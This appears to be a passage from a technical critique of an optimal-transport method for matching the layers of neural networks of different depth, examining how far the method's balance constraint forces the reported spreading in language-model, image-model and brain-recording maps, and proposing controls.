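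A mixture of layers can also score higher than any single layer even when the layers hold the same information. Suppose two deep layers each predict a unit's response with an independent error that varies as much as the response. Each prediction has a correlation of 0.71 with the response, but their average has a correlation of 0.82 because the errors partly cancel. A better score for a soft map therefore does not by itself show that a feature in one shallow layer is distributed over several deep ones.

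### Allowing for rotation

The variant MOT+R also searches for a rotation or reflection, R, for each pair of layers. The cost becomes

C_ℓm = min over Q and R of ‖X_ℓ R_ℓm − Y_m Q_ℓmᵀ‖²,

which is the squared difference between the rotated activations of layer ℓ and the prediction from layer m. The algorithm alternates between two easier problems. With R fixed, it matches units by optimal transport as before. With Q fixed, it finds the best rotation, a standard problem with an exact solution. It then recomputes the layer map from the new costs. For networks A and B, a rotation of 45 degrees raises the correlation between paired units from 0.71 to 1.

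A rotation of 768 units, the width of a medium-sized image transformer, has 294,528 adjustable angles. This extra freedom makes held-out inputs even more important here than for plain MOT.

For some networks, there are good reasons not to rotate. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes of neural activity were consistent between people and between convolutional networks, a family of image models. Kapoor and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, trained from different starting weights. Randomly rotating one copy made the match worse, even among the best-matched units. *Soft Matching Distance* suggests the cause may be operations such as ReLU, which act on each unit separately and so make a network's computation depend on its axes.

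A transformer has no such operation acting directly on its residual stream, so the case for allowing rotations is stronger for transformers than for convolutional networks. Shah and Khosla treat the stream as having no special axes, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found coordinates with extreme values in trained models, so this is only approximately true.

### Results for language models

Shah and Khosla compared four language models: Meta's Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion. They ran 2,552 sentences from a sentence-similarity benchmark through each model and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. Their main comparison is with hard matching, in which each layer of the first model uses only its lowest-cost match in the second. They also tested a version of MOT that keeps only the largest weight in each row of P. The table gives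 the held-out scores, with each model's number of layers in brackets:

| First model | Second model | Hard match | MOT | MOT, largest weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (16) | Llama 3B (28) | 0.505 | 0.558 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.467 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Llama 1B (16) | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Llama 3B (28) | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.498 |
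| Llama 1B (16) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3B (28) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.346 | 0.383 | 0.338 |

MOT beats hard matching for all six pairs, by 0.007 to 0.053. Shah and Khosla credit both the balance that MOT enforces across the whole network and its use of several layers at once. The last column supports only the second explanation. When MOT is limited to one layer, it does slightly worse than hard matching for every pair, so the gain comes from mixing layers rather than from choosing a better one. Mixing could help because the layers' errors cancel. Even a randomly shuffled layer map beats hard matching for four of the six pairs.

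The claim about depth depends more on the shape of the maps. Shah and Khosla measure how closely a map follows the diagonal, the line that joins layers at the same relative position. They place the layers of each network at equal intervals from 0 to 1,

r_ℓ = (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1) and c_m = (m − 1)/(M − 1),

and define the diagonal score, which they call the hierarchy score, as

H = 1 − Σ P_ℓm |r_ℓ − c_m|.

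Because the entries of P add up to 1, the sum is the average distance between matched layers, weighted by mass. The three-layer network has layers at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the six-layer network has layers at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average distance is 0.1, so H is 0.90. A perfectly ordered map can therefore score less than 1 when the networks have different numbers of layers.

| First model | Second model | Diagonal score, hard match | Diagonal score, MOT |
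|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Llama 3B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Llama 1B | Qwen 3B | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MOT's maps are closer to the diagonal in every case, and closest for models of the same family. The improvement is large for four pairs but only 0.03 for the other two, where hard matching already recovers most of the layer order. A map that spreads its mass evenly over all layers would score about two thirds, so the scores are less impressive than they look.

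The transport maps show bands, in which a layer of the shallower model sends its mass to several adjacent layers of the deeper one. The calculation ignores the layers' positions, so the adjacency of the receiving layers reflects something about the activations. This agrees with the bands that Wolfram and Schein found by counting shared neighbours.

### Results for image models

The image models show how much the treatment of rotation can matter. Shah and Khosla used two families of transformers trained without labels: DINOv2, which learns to produce consistent representations of different views of an image, and ViT-MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. They ran 20,000 images from the ImageNet collection through the models and averaged each layer's activations over the patches of an image. The last two columns are diagonal scores, and the others are held-out prediction scores:

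| First model | Second model | Hard match | MOT | MOT+R | MOT+R, largest weight only | Diagonal, MOT | Diagonal, MOT+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small (12) | ViT-MAE Base (12) | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 Small (12) | DINOv2 Large (24) | 0.340 | 0.353 | 0.778 | 0.708 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 Small (12) | ViT-MAE Large (24) | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
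| DINOv2 Small (12) | ViT-MAE Huge (32) | 0.386 | 0.411 | 0.657 | 0.614 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 Small (12) | DINOv2 Giant (40) | 0.433 | 0.466 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ViT-MAE Base (12) | DINOv2 Large (24) | 0.624 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ViT-MAE Base (12) | ViT-MAE Large (24) | 0.598 | 0.588 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ViT-MAE Base (12) | ViT-MAE Huge (32) | 0.417 | 0.149 | 0.788 | 0.760 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
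| ViT-MAE Base (12) | DINOv2 Giant (40) | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| ViT-MAE Huge (32) | DINOv2 Giant (40) | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.614 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Without rotations, MOT beats hard matching for only five of the ten pairs, and some of its maps are noisy. The map from ViT-MAE Base to DINOv2 Giant has a diagonal score of 0.60, no better than an evenly spread map. Adding rotations improves prediction for all ten pairs. For this pair, it raises the diagonal score to 0.91 and the prediction score from 0.202 to 0.580.

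Rotations bring out clean layer-to-layer matches that plain MOT misses in the noisiest maps, but they raise the diagonal score for only three pairs of networks and lower it for six. Shah and Khosla conclude more broadly that rotations bring out such matches. DINOv2 Small and ViT-MAE Base both have 12 layers, so MOT matches them one to one. Without rotations, it pairs every layer with its counterpart, for a diagonal score of 1.00, but those matches predict activations poorly. The predictions are twice as good with rotations, even though MOT then pairs some layers with different partners.

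MOT+R also scores far higher than hard matching with rotations, but that baseline is weak. The baseline's diagonal score is 0.50 for all ten pairs, which is what we would get if every layer of the first model were matched to the same layer of the second, either the first or the last. It often predicts worse than hard matching without rotations. For ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Large, its prediction score is 0.283, compared with 0.624 without rotations.

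The version of MOT+R that keeps only the largest weight is a fairer comparison, and it is directly relevant to whether depth splits one layer's computation into steps. For the nine pairs of unequal depth, using the whole band of layers instead of one changes the score by between −0.025 and 0.070. A single deep layer, suitably rotated, predicts a shallow layer almost as well as the band does, so the matching layers must carry much the same information about the shallow layer. That would be unsurprising in a residual network, and it doesn't show that each matching layer contributes a separate part of the computation.

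### The missing rotations in language models

Shah and Khosla did not use rotations in their main language-model experiments because doing so required too much computation. Matching the units of two layers with n units each takes on the order of n³ log n operations, so doubling the width increases the number of operations more than eightfold. The two Llama models alone have 448 pairs of layers, and MOT+R matches the units of each pair repeatedly as it adjusts the rotation.

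This gap matters because language models are transformers too, and the image results show that rotations can change which layers match. The bands in the language-model maps come from the version of the method that produced noisy maps for some image models. Allowing rotations might sharpen, widen or move those bands.

Shah and Khosla ran MOT+R on one language-model pair, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B, while testing the effect of discarding some of Llama's units. With most of the units kept, MOT+R predicted Qwen's activations substantially better than plain MOT, and with only 10% of them it still scored nearly 0.5. They report no diagonal score for this run, so we can't tell from it whether the layer map would change. Qwen also has more layers than Llama, 24 against 16, despite having fewer parameters.

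### Matching brain areas

Brain recordings provide a check on the method, because neuroscientists already know which areas correspond between people. Shah and Khosla used functional MRI recordings of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. They treated four areas of the visual cortex, V1 to V4, as layers and each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) as a unit. For all six pairs of people, MOT matched each area with the same area in the other person, giving a diagonal score of 1.00. Hard matching had diagonal scores between 0.93 and 0.98, but it predicted responses as well as MOT or slightly better. For the first pair, the prediction scores were 0.245 for hard matching and 0.244 for MOT.

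Keeping the four areas separate also produced higher scores (0.197 to 0.244) than pooling them and matching voxels without regard to area (0.158 to 0.184).

In another test, they added a third level to the method and matched 154 checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run of a small Pythia language model with those from a second run. The matches roughly followed training order, while hard matching showed no clear order. Both experiments suggest that MOT's costs contain enough information to recover a sensible order. However, both compare sequences of equal length, where MOT matches one to one, so they don't test what it means when MOT spreads one item's mass over several others.

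Comparisons between brains and image models involve unequal lengths, with four brain areas matched to 12 to 40 model layers. In some maps, early visual areas matched early layers and later areas matched deeper ones, but other maps were noisier. Average prediction scores were 0.072 to 0.127 without rotations and 0.145 to 0.163 with them. For DINOv2 Giant, a shuffled map without rotations did slightly better than the real one for all four people. MOT still returned a soft map in each case, so a soft map is not by itself evidence of a meaningful correspondence.

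### From spread mass to processing steps

Shah and Khosla infer how the networks compute from the similarities in the language-model maps. They write that the spreading "reflects how additional depth refines and spreads computations", and on this basis they describe the deep layers as "multiple processing steps". They did not remove, swap or alter any layer to test this, and MOT uses only recorded activations.

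MOT therefore couldn't distinguish the parity networks P and Q, whose activations are identical although only P works in stages. It also couldn't detect which layer runs first, because it never uses the layers' positions.

The prediction scores aren't evidence for stages either. MOT sums separate predictions from the deep layers, so the order of the layers doesn't affect the total. If D1 held only a half-finished result and D2 the finished one, mixing in D1's prediction could easily make the total worse. An improvement is easier to explain if the layers hold different parts of the result, or similar states whose errors partly cancel. This is only weak evidence against stages, because the residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar whatever they compute.

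## How much of the spreading the method itself forces

In MOT's maps for language models, each layer of the shallower model sends mass to several layers of the deeper one. The method's rules make this unavoidable, because they determine roughly how widely a shallow layer must spread its mass, whatever the activations are. Shah and Khosla do not separate this forced spreading from any that the networks themselves cause, and there seems to be no published reply that does.

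### The smallest possible spread

MOT's balance constraint makes each of the L shallow layers give out a mass of 1/L and each of the M deep layers receive 1/M. A shallow layer can't send more than 1/M to any one deep layer, so it needs at least

(1/L) ÷ (1/M) = M/L

deep layers, rounded up. For Llama 1B and 3B, with 16 and 28 layers, M/L is 1.75, so every layer of the smaller model must use at least two layers of the larger one.

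There is also an upper limit on the number of nonzero entries in a corner solution, meaning a plan that is not an average of two other valid plans. At least one optimal plan is always a corner solution. Peyré and Cuturi prove that the limit is L + M − 1, because the links between sources and destinations in a corner solution can't form a loop. If they did, we could send a little extra mass around the loop in either direction, and the original plan would be the average of the two results. For the two Llama models, the limit is 43 entries, or 2.69 per layer of the smaller model.

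Counting links also gives a better lower limit. The links sort the layers into separate groups, and within each group the shallow layers must give out exactly as much in total as the deep layers receive. For 16 and 28 layers, the smallest balanced group has 4 shallow layers and 7 deep ones, since 4/16 = 7/28, so there can be at most four groups. Joining 44 layers into four groups takes at least 40 links. In general, the minimum for networks with L and M layers is L + M minus the greatest common divisor of L and M.

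These limits give the following ranges for Shah and Khosla's language models, whatever the models compute:

| Shallower model | Deeper model | Deep layers per shallow layer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (16) | Llama 3B (28) | 2.50–2.69 |
| Llama 1B (16) | Qwen 0.5B (24) | 2.00–2.44 |
| Llama 1B (16) | Qwen 3B (36) | 3.00–3.19 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Llama 3B (28) | 2.00–2.13 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Qwen 3B (36) | 2.00–2.46 |
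| Llama 3B (28) | Qwen 3B (36) | 2.14–2.25 |

A mixture of equally optimal plans can have more entries than the upper limit, but no valid plan can have fewer than the minimum. Llama 3B has only four more layers than Qwen 0.5B, yet every Qwen layer has to split its mass.

When one depth is a multiple of the other, any corner solution matches each shallow layer to the same number of deep layers, in equal shares. Nickel, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting transportation problems under Monge costs*, note that if all the supplies and demands are whole numbers, so are the shipments in any corner solution. With 12 and 24 layers, we can measure mass in units of 1/24. Each shallow layer then sends out two units, and each deep layer receives one, which must come from a single shallow layer. Each shallow layer is therefore matched to exactly two deep layers. In four of Shah and Khosla's ten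 comparisons of image models, one depth is a multiple of the other.

When the depths are equal, the same argument gives a one-to-one match. This is why MOT and the version that keeps only the largest weight have identical scores for Shah and Khosla's two 12-layer image models (0.289) and for all six pairs of people. Spreading can't appear in these maps, even if one network uses several layers for a job that the other does in one and makes up the difference elsewhere. Whether spreading appears depends only on whether the depths differ, so its presence is not evidence that depth splits up a layer's computation.

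### Two layers against three

The smallest interesting case has two shallow layers with a mass of 1/2 each and three deep layers that receive 1/3 each. If the layers match in order, the map is:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In all six corner solutions, each shallow layer takes the whole of one deep layer and half of another. The activations determine which deep layer S1 and S2 share and which of the other two goes to S1, but not how much they share.

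Now suppose that D2 has nothing to do with either shallow layer. With invented costs, where 1 means uncorrelated, we might have:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| S2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

MOT returns the same map as before, with a total transport cost of 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the next best corner solution. D2 has to receive 1/3 of the weight, and taking it equally from S1 and S2 lets D1 and D3 be matched entirely to the correct layers. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that D2 finishes S1's computation and begins S2's.

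### Why the matched layers are neighbours

The constraint alone doesn't require a shallow layer's matches to be next to one another. That depends on the costs, but a weak condition is enough. Suppose that for any two shallow layers i < i′ and any two deep layers j < j′,

C_ij + C_i′j′ ≤ C_ij′ + C_i′j.

This is the Monge condition, which means that matching the earlier layers with each other and the later layers with each other has a total cost no higher than matching each earlier layer with the other network's later one. If a plan contains such a crossing, we can undo it without raising the total cost, so there is always an optimal plan with no crossings. As Nickel and colleagues note, the condition holds when the cost is the distance |i − j| between two positions on a line.

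A simple procedure, the northwest-corner rule, then finds an optimal plan. It starts in the top-left corner of the table and sends as much mass as possible from S1 to D1. When a shallow layer runs out of mass, the rule moves down one row, and when a deep layer is full, it moves right one column. In the two-to-three case, S1 sends 1/3 to D1 and its remaining 1/6 to D2. S2 then sends D2 the 1/6 it still needs and sends 1/3 to D3.

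The rule does not use the cost values. *A new look at departure time choice equilibrium models with heterogeneous users* (2020), which applies the same mathematics to rush-hour traffic, points out that it is therefore possible to find an optimal plan knowing only that the costs satisfy the Monge condition. If the inequality is strict, that plan is the only optimal one. The inequality is strict, for example, when the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference between two positions, such as the squared difference.

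For MOT, this means that any two pairs of networks with the same depths and strictly Monge costs get exactly the same map. To draw it, divide one line into L equal parts and an identical line into M equal parts, and lay them side by side. The mass that S_ℓ sends to D_m is the length of their overlap:

P_ℓm = max(0, min(ℓ/L, m/M) − max((ℓ − 1)/L, (m − 1)/M)).

With 16 and 28 layers, the pattern repeats after every four shallow layers and seven deep ones. The table shows the percentage of each shallow layer's mass that goes to each deep layer:

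| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 14 | 57 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 57 | 14 | 0 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 57 |

This contains no information about the two language models except their depths and the fact that their costs are ordered in this way. The smooth bands, in which some layers spread more than others, only look like a finding about the models.

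We can expect roughly ordered costs in residual networks, because the streams after two layers differ by the sum of the updates in between. If the updates are all the same size and at right angles to one another, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of layers between them, which satisfies the Monge condition. Correlation distance fits this pattern less well, because it levels off near 1 once layers have little in common. Peyré and Cuturi warn that optimal plans look very different when cost is a concave function of distance, rising more and more slowly.

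However, the Monge condition is sufficient but not necessary for matching layers in order. The invented similarity scores for three shallow layers and six deep ones break it. Matching S1 with D4 and S2 with D6 has a total cost of 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, while matching S1 with D6 and S2 with D4 has a total cost of 0.80 + 0.18 = 0.98. MOT still matches the layers in order, because the violation involves pairings whose costs are too high to affect the optimal matching.

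### Idle layers produce the same bands

Persistence, in which the state barely changes over several layers, is enough to produce bands. For example, a three-layer network can be made six layers deep by inserting an idle layer, which adds nothing to the residual stream, after each layer. D1 and D2 are then exact copies of S1, D3 and D4 of S2, and D5 and D6 of S3. Each shallow layer can send its mass to its own two copies at zero transport cost, so that map is optimal. Each shallow layer's matches are consecutive and carry equal mass, even though the added layers compute nothing.

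If we put all three idle layers at the end instead, D1 is a copy of S1, D2 is a copy of S2, and D3 to D6 are copies of S3. The correct match would give one deep layer to S1, one to S2 and four to S3, but the balance constraint doesn't allow that. Suppose the mismatch between two original layers grows with the square of the distance between them. The valid map with the least total mismatch then gives every shallow layer two deep layers, and it matches S1 with D2 even though D2 is a copy of S2.

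The constraint can also hide where a network's extra depth lies. Wolfram and Schein showed that the 80-layer Llama model has most of its extra layers in the middle. MOT could not have shown this, because it would have to match every layer of the 32-layer Mistral model, including the early ones, with at least three Llama layers.

MOT can reveal whether matches follow the order of the layers. If the costs had nothing to do with depth, each shallow layer would still have several matches, but they would be scattered over the deep network. Consecutive matches in roughly the right order are therefore evidence that layers at similar depths resemble each other. They support the claim of correspondence, but are just as compatible with idle layers as with layers that split the computation into stages.

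### What shuffling the map does to the scores

The prediction scores might still show that the bands identify the right layers. As a control, Shah and Khosla shuffled the rows of the layer map, so that each shallow layer used a set of deep layers that MOT had chosen for a different shallow layer. The matches between individual units remained optimal for each new pair of layers.

| First model | Second model | MOT | Shuffled map | Hard match |
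|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B | Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The shuffled map beats the best hard match for four of the six pairs, and for five it beats the version of MOT that keeps only the largest weight. Shah and Khosla expected shuffled maps to do reasonably well because the units are still matched optimally. This explains the high scores, but not why several wrong layers predict better than the single best one. That is probably because averaging the layers' predictions cancels some of their errors.

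We can use the shuffled-map control to estimate how much of MOT's advantage over hard matching depends on choosing the right layers. For Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, MOT beats hard matching by 0.037 and the shuffled map beats it by 0.028, about three quarters as much. The share is about 60% for Llama 1B and Qwen 3B, half for the two Qwen models, and only a tenth for the two Llama models, where choosing the right layers matters much more. For the remaining two pairs, the shuffled map does worse than hard matching, so MOT's whole advantage depends on the choice of layers, but that advantage is only about 0.01.

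In the brain recordings, averaging can't offset the effect of shuffling, because each person has four visual areas and every area has one match, shuffled or not. Shuffling lowers the scores there by 40 to 45%, for example from 0.244 to 0.135, compared with only 2 to 9% in the language models.

Averaging is only one reason for this difference. In the two 12-layer image models, which also match one to one, shuffling lowers the score by only 10%, from 0.289 to 0.259. The layers of a transformer can be similar enough that the wrong layer still predicts fairly well. The shuffled map beats hard matching in only one of the ten pairs of image models, so the language-model result is not a general property of the method.

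### Diagonal scores against chance

Even a map with no order has a diagonal score well above 0. Two points chosen at random on a line of length 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so an evenly spread map scores about 2/3. For the depths of the language models, the exact score is 0.65 or 0.66. Shuffled maps have the same average score, because every shallow layer is equally likely to take any row's matches.

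At the other end of the scale, a perfectly ordered map of the kind that the northwest-corner rule produces scores 0.98 or 0.99 for these models. Shah and Khosla's results all lie between these two values:

| Pair | MOT's diagonal score | Position between chance (0%) and perfect order (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.96 | 94% |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.93 | 83% |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.86 | 63% |
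| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.86 | 62% |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.85 | 60% |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.83 | 52% |

The order is strong within model families but much weaker between them. A score of 0.83 means matched layers are on average 17% of the network's depth apart, or about six layers in Qwen 3B. The clearest map, for the two Llama models, is also the closest to the map that any ordered costs would give.

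Some of the image results are no better than chance. A shuffled one-to-one map of 12 layers typically scores within about 0.07 of the average. Plain MOT's scores of 0.60 for ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Giant, and 0.68 for ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, fall within that range. Both pairs score clearly above it only with rotations.

Hard matching does badly on the same measure, scoring between 0.59 and 0.67 for four of the six language-model pairs, about the same as a random map. The balance constraint is why MOT finds order in the same costs where hard matching finds almost none.

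### The case for the constraint

Shah and Khosla impose balance so that no layer can dominate the map while others go unused. When they combined hard matching with rotations, a single end layer seems to have taken every match.

A flexible measure of similarity doesn't solve the problem. Shah and Khosla also tried hard matching by linear prediction, which predicts each unit from a weighted sum of all the units in another layer. This predicted language-model activations far better than MOT (scores of 0.69 to 0.85, against 0.38 to 0.56), but its layer maps had no clear order. Many deep layers probably predict a given shallow layer almost equally well, so small differences determine which one is chosen as the match.

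The constraint helps because it cancels differences that shift all of a layer's costs equally. Suppose deep layer m is unusually similar to every shallow layer, which lowers every cost in its column by the same amount, b. Because the constraint fixes the column's mass at 1/M, the total cost of every valid plan falls by b/M, and the optimal plan doesn't change. With hard matching, a large enough b would make layer m the best match for every shallow layer.

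A disadvantage of the same cancellation is that raising all the costs in a column doesn't change the plan either, so the map looks the same whether a deep layer resembles every layer it's compared with or none of them. That is why MOT assigned the unrelated layer D2 a place in the map. Publishing the table of costs beside each map would let readers tell the two cases apart.

### Better tests

Partial transport removes the requirement that every layer must find a match. Kapoor and colleagues use it for units, but their rules would work equally well for layers:

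Σ_m P_ℓm ≤ 1/L, Σ_ℓ P_ℓm ≤ 1/M, Σ P_ℓm = s,

where s is the fraction of the mass that the plan must match. In the two-to-three example with an unrelated D2, setting s = 2/3 matches S1 with D1 and S2 with D3, and leaves D2 out. The total cost falls from 0.40 to 0.07.

For two networks, the largest s that allows a one-to-one match is L/M, which is 0.57 for the two Llama models. Researchers could raise s from there to 1 and record how fast the matching cost rises. A sharp rise would mean that the extra deep layers are poor matches, included only because of the constraint. Kapoor and colleagues choose s by plotting cost against s and finding the sharpest bend. In a simulation with populations of 120 and 190 units, this correctly identified the 90 noise units in the larger population, but they caution that it may not work as well in general.

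Their brain data give an idea of how much dropping the requirement can help. They pooled two visual areas in each of two people, matched the voxels, and measured the share of matches that joined corresponding areas. For one pair of areas, partial matching raised that share from 83% to 97% but kept only 42% of the voxels. For many other pairs, the improvement was less than one percentage point.

Partial transport would not remove idle layers, because an idle layer closely matches whatever its predecessor matched. Partial transport also keeps the limit of 1/M on the mass each deep layer receives. Unbalanced transport, which Peyré and Cuturi describe as allowing mass to appear or disappear, can relax that limit too. Without any constraint on the deep layers, each shallow layer sends all its mass to its best match, which is hard matching. Researchers could start there and slowly increase a penalty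 for unequal totals until they reach MOT's map. If the bands appear only under a heavy penalty, they come mainly from the constraint.

Another control would treat 16 evenly spaced layers of Llama 3B as a separate shallow network and match them with all 28 layers of the same model. MOT would again have to match each of the 16 with at least 2.5 layers on average, but the resulting bands couldn't be evidence that depth splits a layer's computation into steps, because each layer of the "shallow" network is a single layer of the deep one. If the map between Llama 1B and Llama 3B looks much the same, its bands aren't evidence of splitting either.

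Those 16 layers could also serve as an equal-depth control for Llama 1B. MOT would match the two sets of layers one to one, and researchers could compare the resulting prediction score with the score from all 28 layers. A fair comparison would have to account for averaging, for instance by letting hard matching use each layer's two or three best matches instead of one.

Finally, researchers could add 12 idle layers to Llama 1B and match the padded model with the original. Because the added layers do nothing, any band in the resulting map would show how MOT represents depth without computation. Moving the idle layers to the beginning, middle or end would also show how far the constraint pulls matches away from their correct positions.

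## Image classifiers of different depth compared

Researchers had compared networks of different depth for years before Shah and Khosla applied optimal transport to the problem. Most of that earlier work dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns small image classifiers. The basic method is to compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and examine the resulting table. The method doesn't require a shallow layer to match several deep ones, so any such spread in the table comes from the activations or the similarity score.

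### How centred kernel alignment works

The usual score was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which became popular through *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same inputs, after subtracting each unit's mean. In its most common form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if both layers put the inputs in the same positions relative to one another, apart from overall scale.

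Directions with a lot of variance dominate the score. We can see this by rewriting it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for as much of a layer's variance as possible. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the two layers' principal components, written as unit-length lists with one number per input, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances they explain, then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

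Two layers can have a CKA of 0.98 even if they share only one component, which explains half the variance in each. This happens when the other half in each layer is split equally among 50 components that are unrelated to the other layer.

### Where the extra layers go

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* tests similarity scores on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test matches each layer with the most similar layer in another copy. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with canonical correlation, an older family of scores that gives minor directions as much weight as major ones. The poor result for regression fits Shah and Khosla's finding that matching language-model layers by linear prediction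 gave no clear order.

In the same paper, the researchers took a convolutional network without skip connections, the links in a residual network that add a layer's input to its output, and made it deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. In the network with eight times the depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped gaining accuracy before the halfway point of this network.

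This is persistence in a real network, with the idle layers at the end. It is also the arrangement that MOT's balance constraint misrepresents.

Residual networks did not have this problem. The researchers compared networks of different depths, with and without skip connections, and concluded that the new layers are in effect "inserted in between the old layers". This is evidence against compositional assembly, which predicts new layers on top, and is the earliest version of the pattern that Shah and Khosla found in language models. However, the conclusion comes from looking at tables of similarity scores, and new layers could fit in between the old ones under any of the five readings.

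The matches also cover only part of what the layers represent. Two copies of the same network agreed closely along their largest principal components, which were far fewer than the layers' dimensions. In the second-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

### Blocks of near-identical layers

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) extended these comparisons to residual networks (ResNets) of many depths and widths. The number in a ResNet's name counts its convolutions, and each residual layer contains more than one. Going from ResNet-32 to ResNet-164 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 93.5% to 94.4%, so most of the added layers can't have improved it much.

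In the smaller networks, similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers. In the very deep or very wide ones, many consecutive layers had almost identical representations, which appeared as a bright square in the table of CKA scores. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. Its size and position varied between training runs, but it appeared in every one, and it also appeared in networks without skip connections. Networks that had no block when trained on all the data developed one when trained on less, so the cause seemed to be a network's size relative to its training set.

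Inside a block, a single principal component explained most of the variance, and the layers passed it on nearly unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component, the block almost disappeared. Simple classifiers trained on the layers improved little between the start and end of the block, and deleting some of its layers reduced accuracy only slightly. These results look like persistence, although each layer still applied a nonlinear operation to its input.

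In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the shared component to a small group of images that produced far larger activations than the rest. These images looked alike in some simple way, such as having a similar background colour. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its starting weights. Filling a whole image with the preferred colour produced even larger activations.

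When Nguyen and colleagues left the most extreme 10% of images out of the CKA calculation, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also prevented the block during training by penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. This did not reduce accuracy, and it slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

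So we can infer little from a large block of similar layers about how the network processes most images. For the other 90% of images, the same layers differ from one another much as layers do in smaller networks. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small datasets and note that language models need separate study. In Liu and colleagues' language model, the state of a few tokens barely changes, which may be a similar effect.

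### What the blocks mean for a spread match

The extreme images vary from one training run to the next, so the layers in one network's block are very unlike those in another's. A layer of the shallow network would have no good match in a deep network's block. MOT would match the block's layers anyway, and the result could look like one shallow layer's computation spread over many deep layers.

MOT compares units by correlation, which is also sensitive to extreme inputs. Suppose two units respond identically to 1,000 images, with responses of typical size 1. If one unit's response to a single image rises to 100, and the other's rises to 100 on a different image, their correlation falls from 1 to about 0.09. Two otherwise unrelated units that both respond with 100 to the same image have a correlation of about 0.91. Anyone who finds a spread match could therefore check it by removing the inputs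 with the largest activations and recomputing the map.

Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep networks of similar accuracy and found that, outside the blocks, layers in one network broadly matched layers at the same proportion of total depth in the other. Wolfram and Schein's results for language models support this, except that the extra depth was concentrated in the middle of the network.

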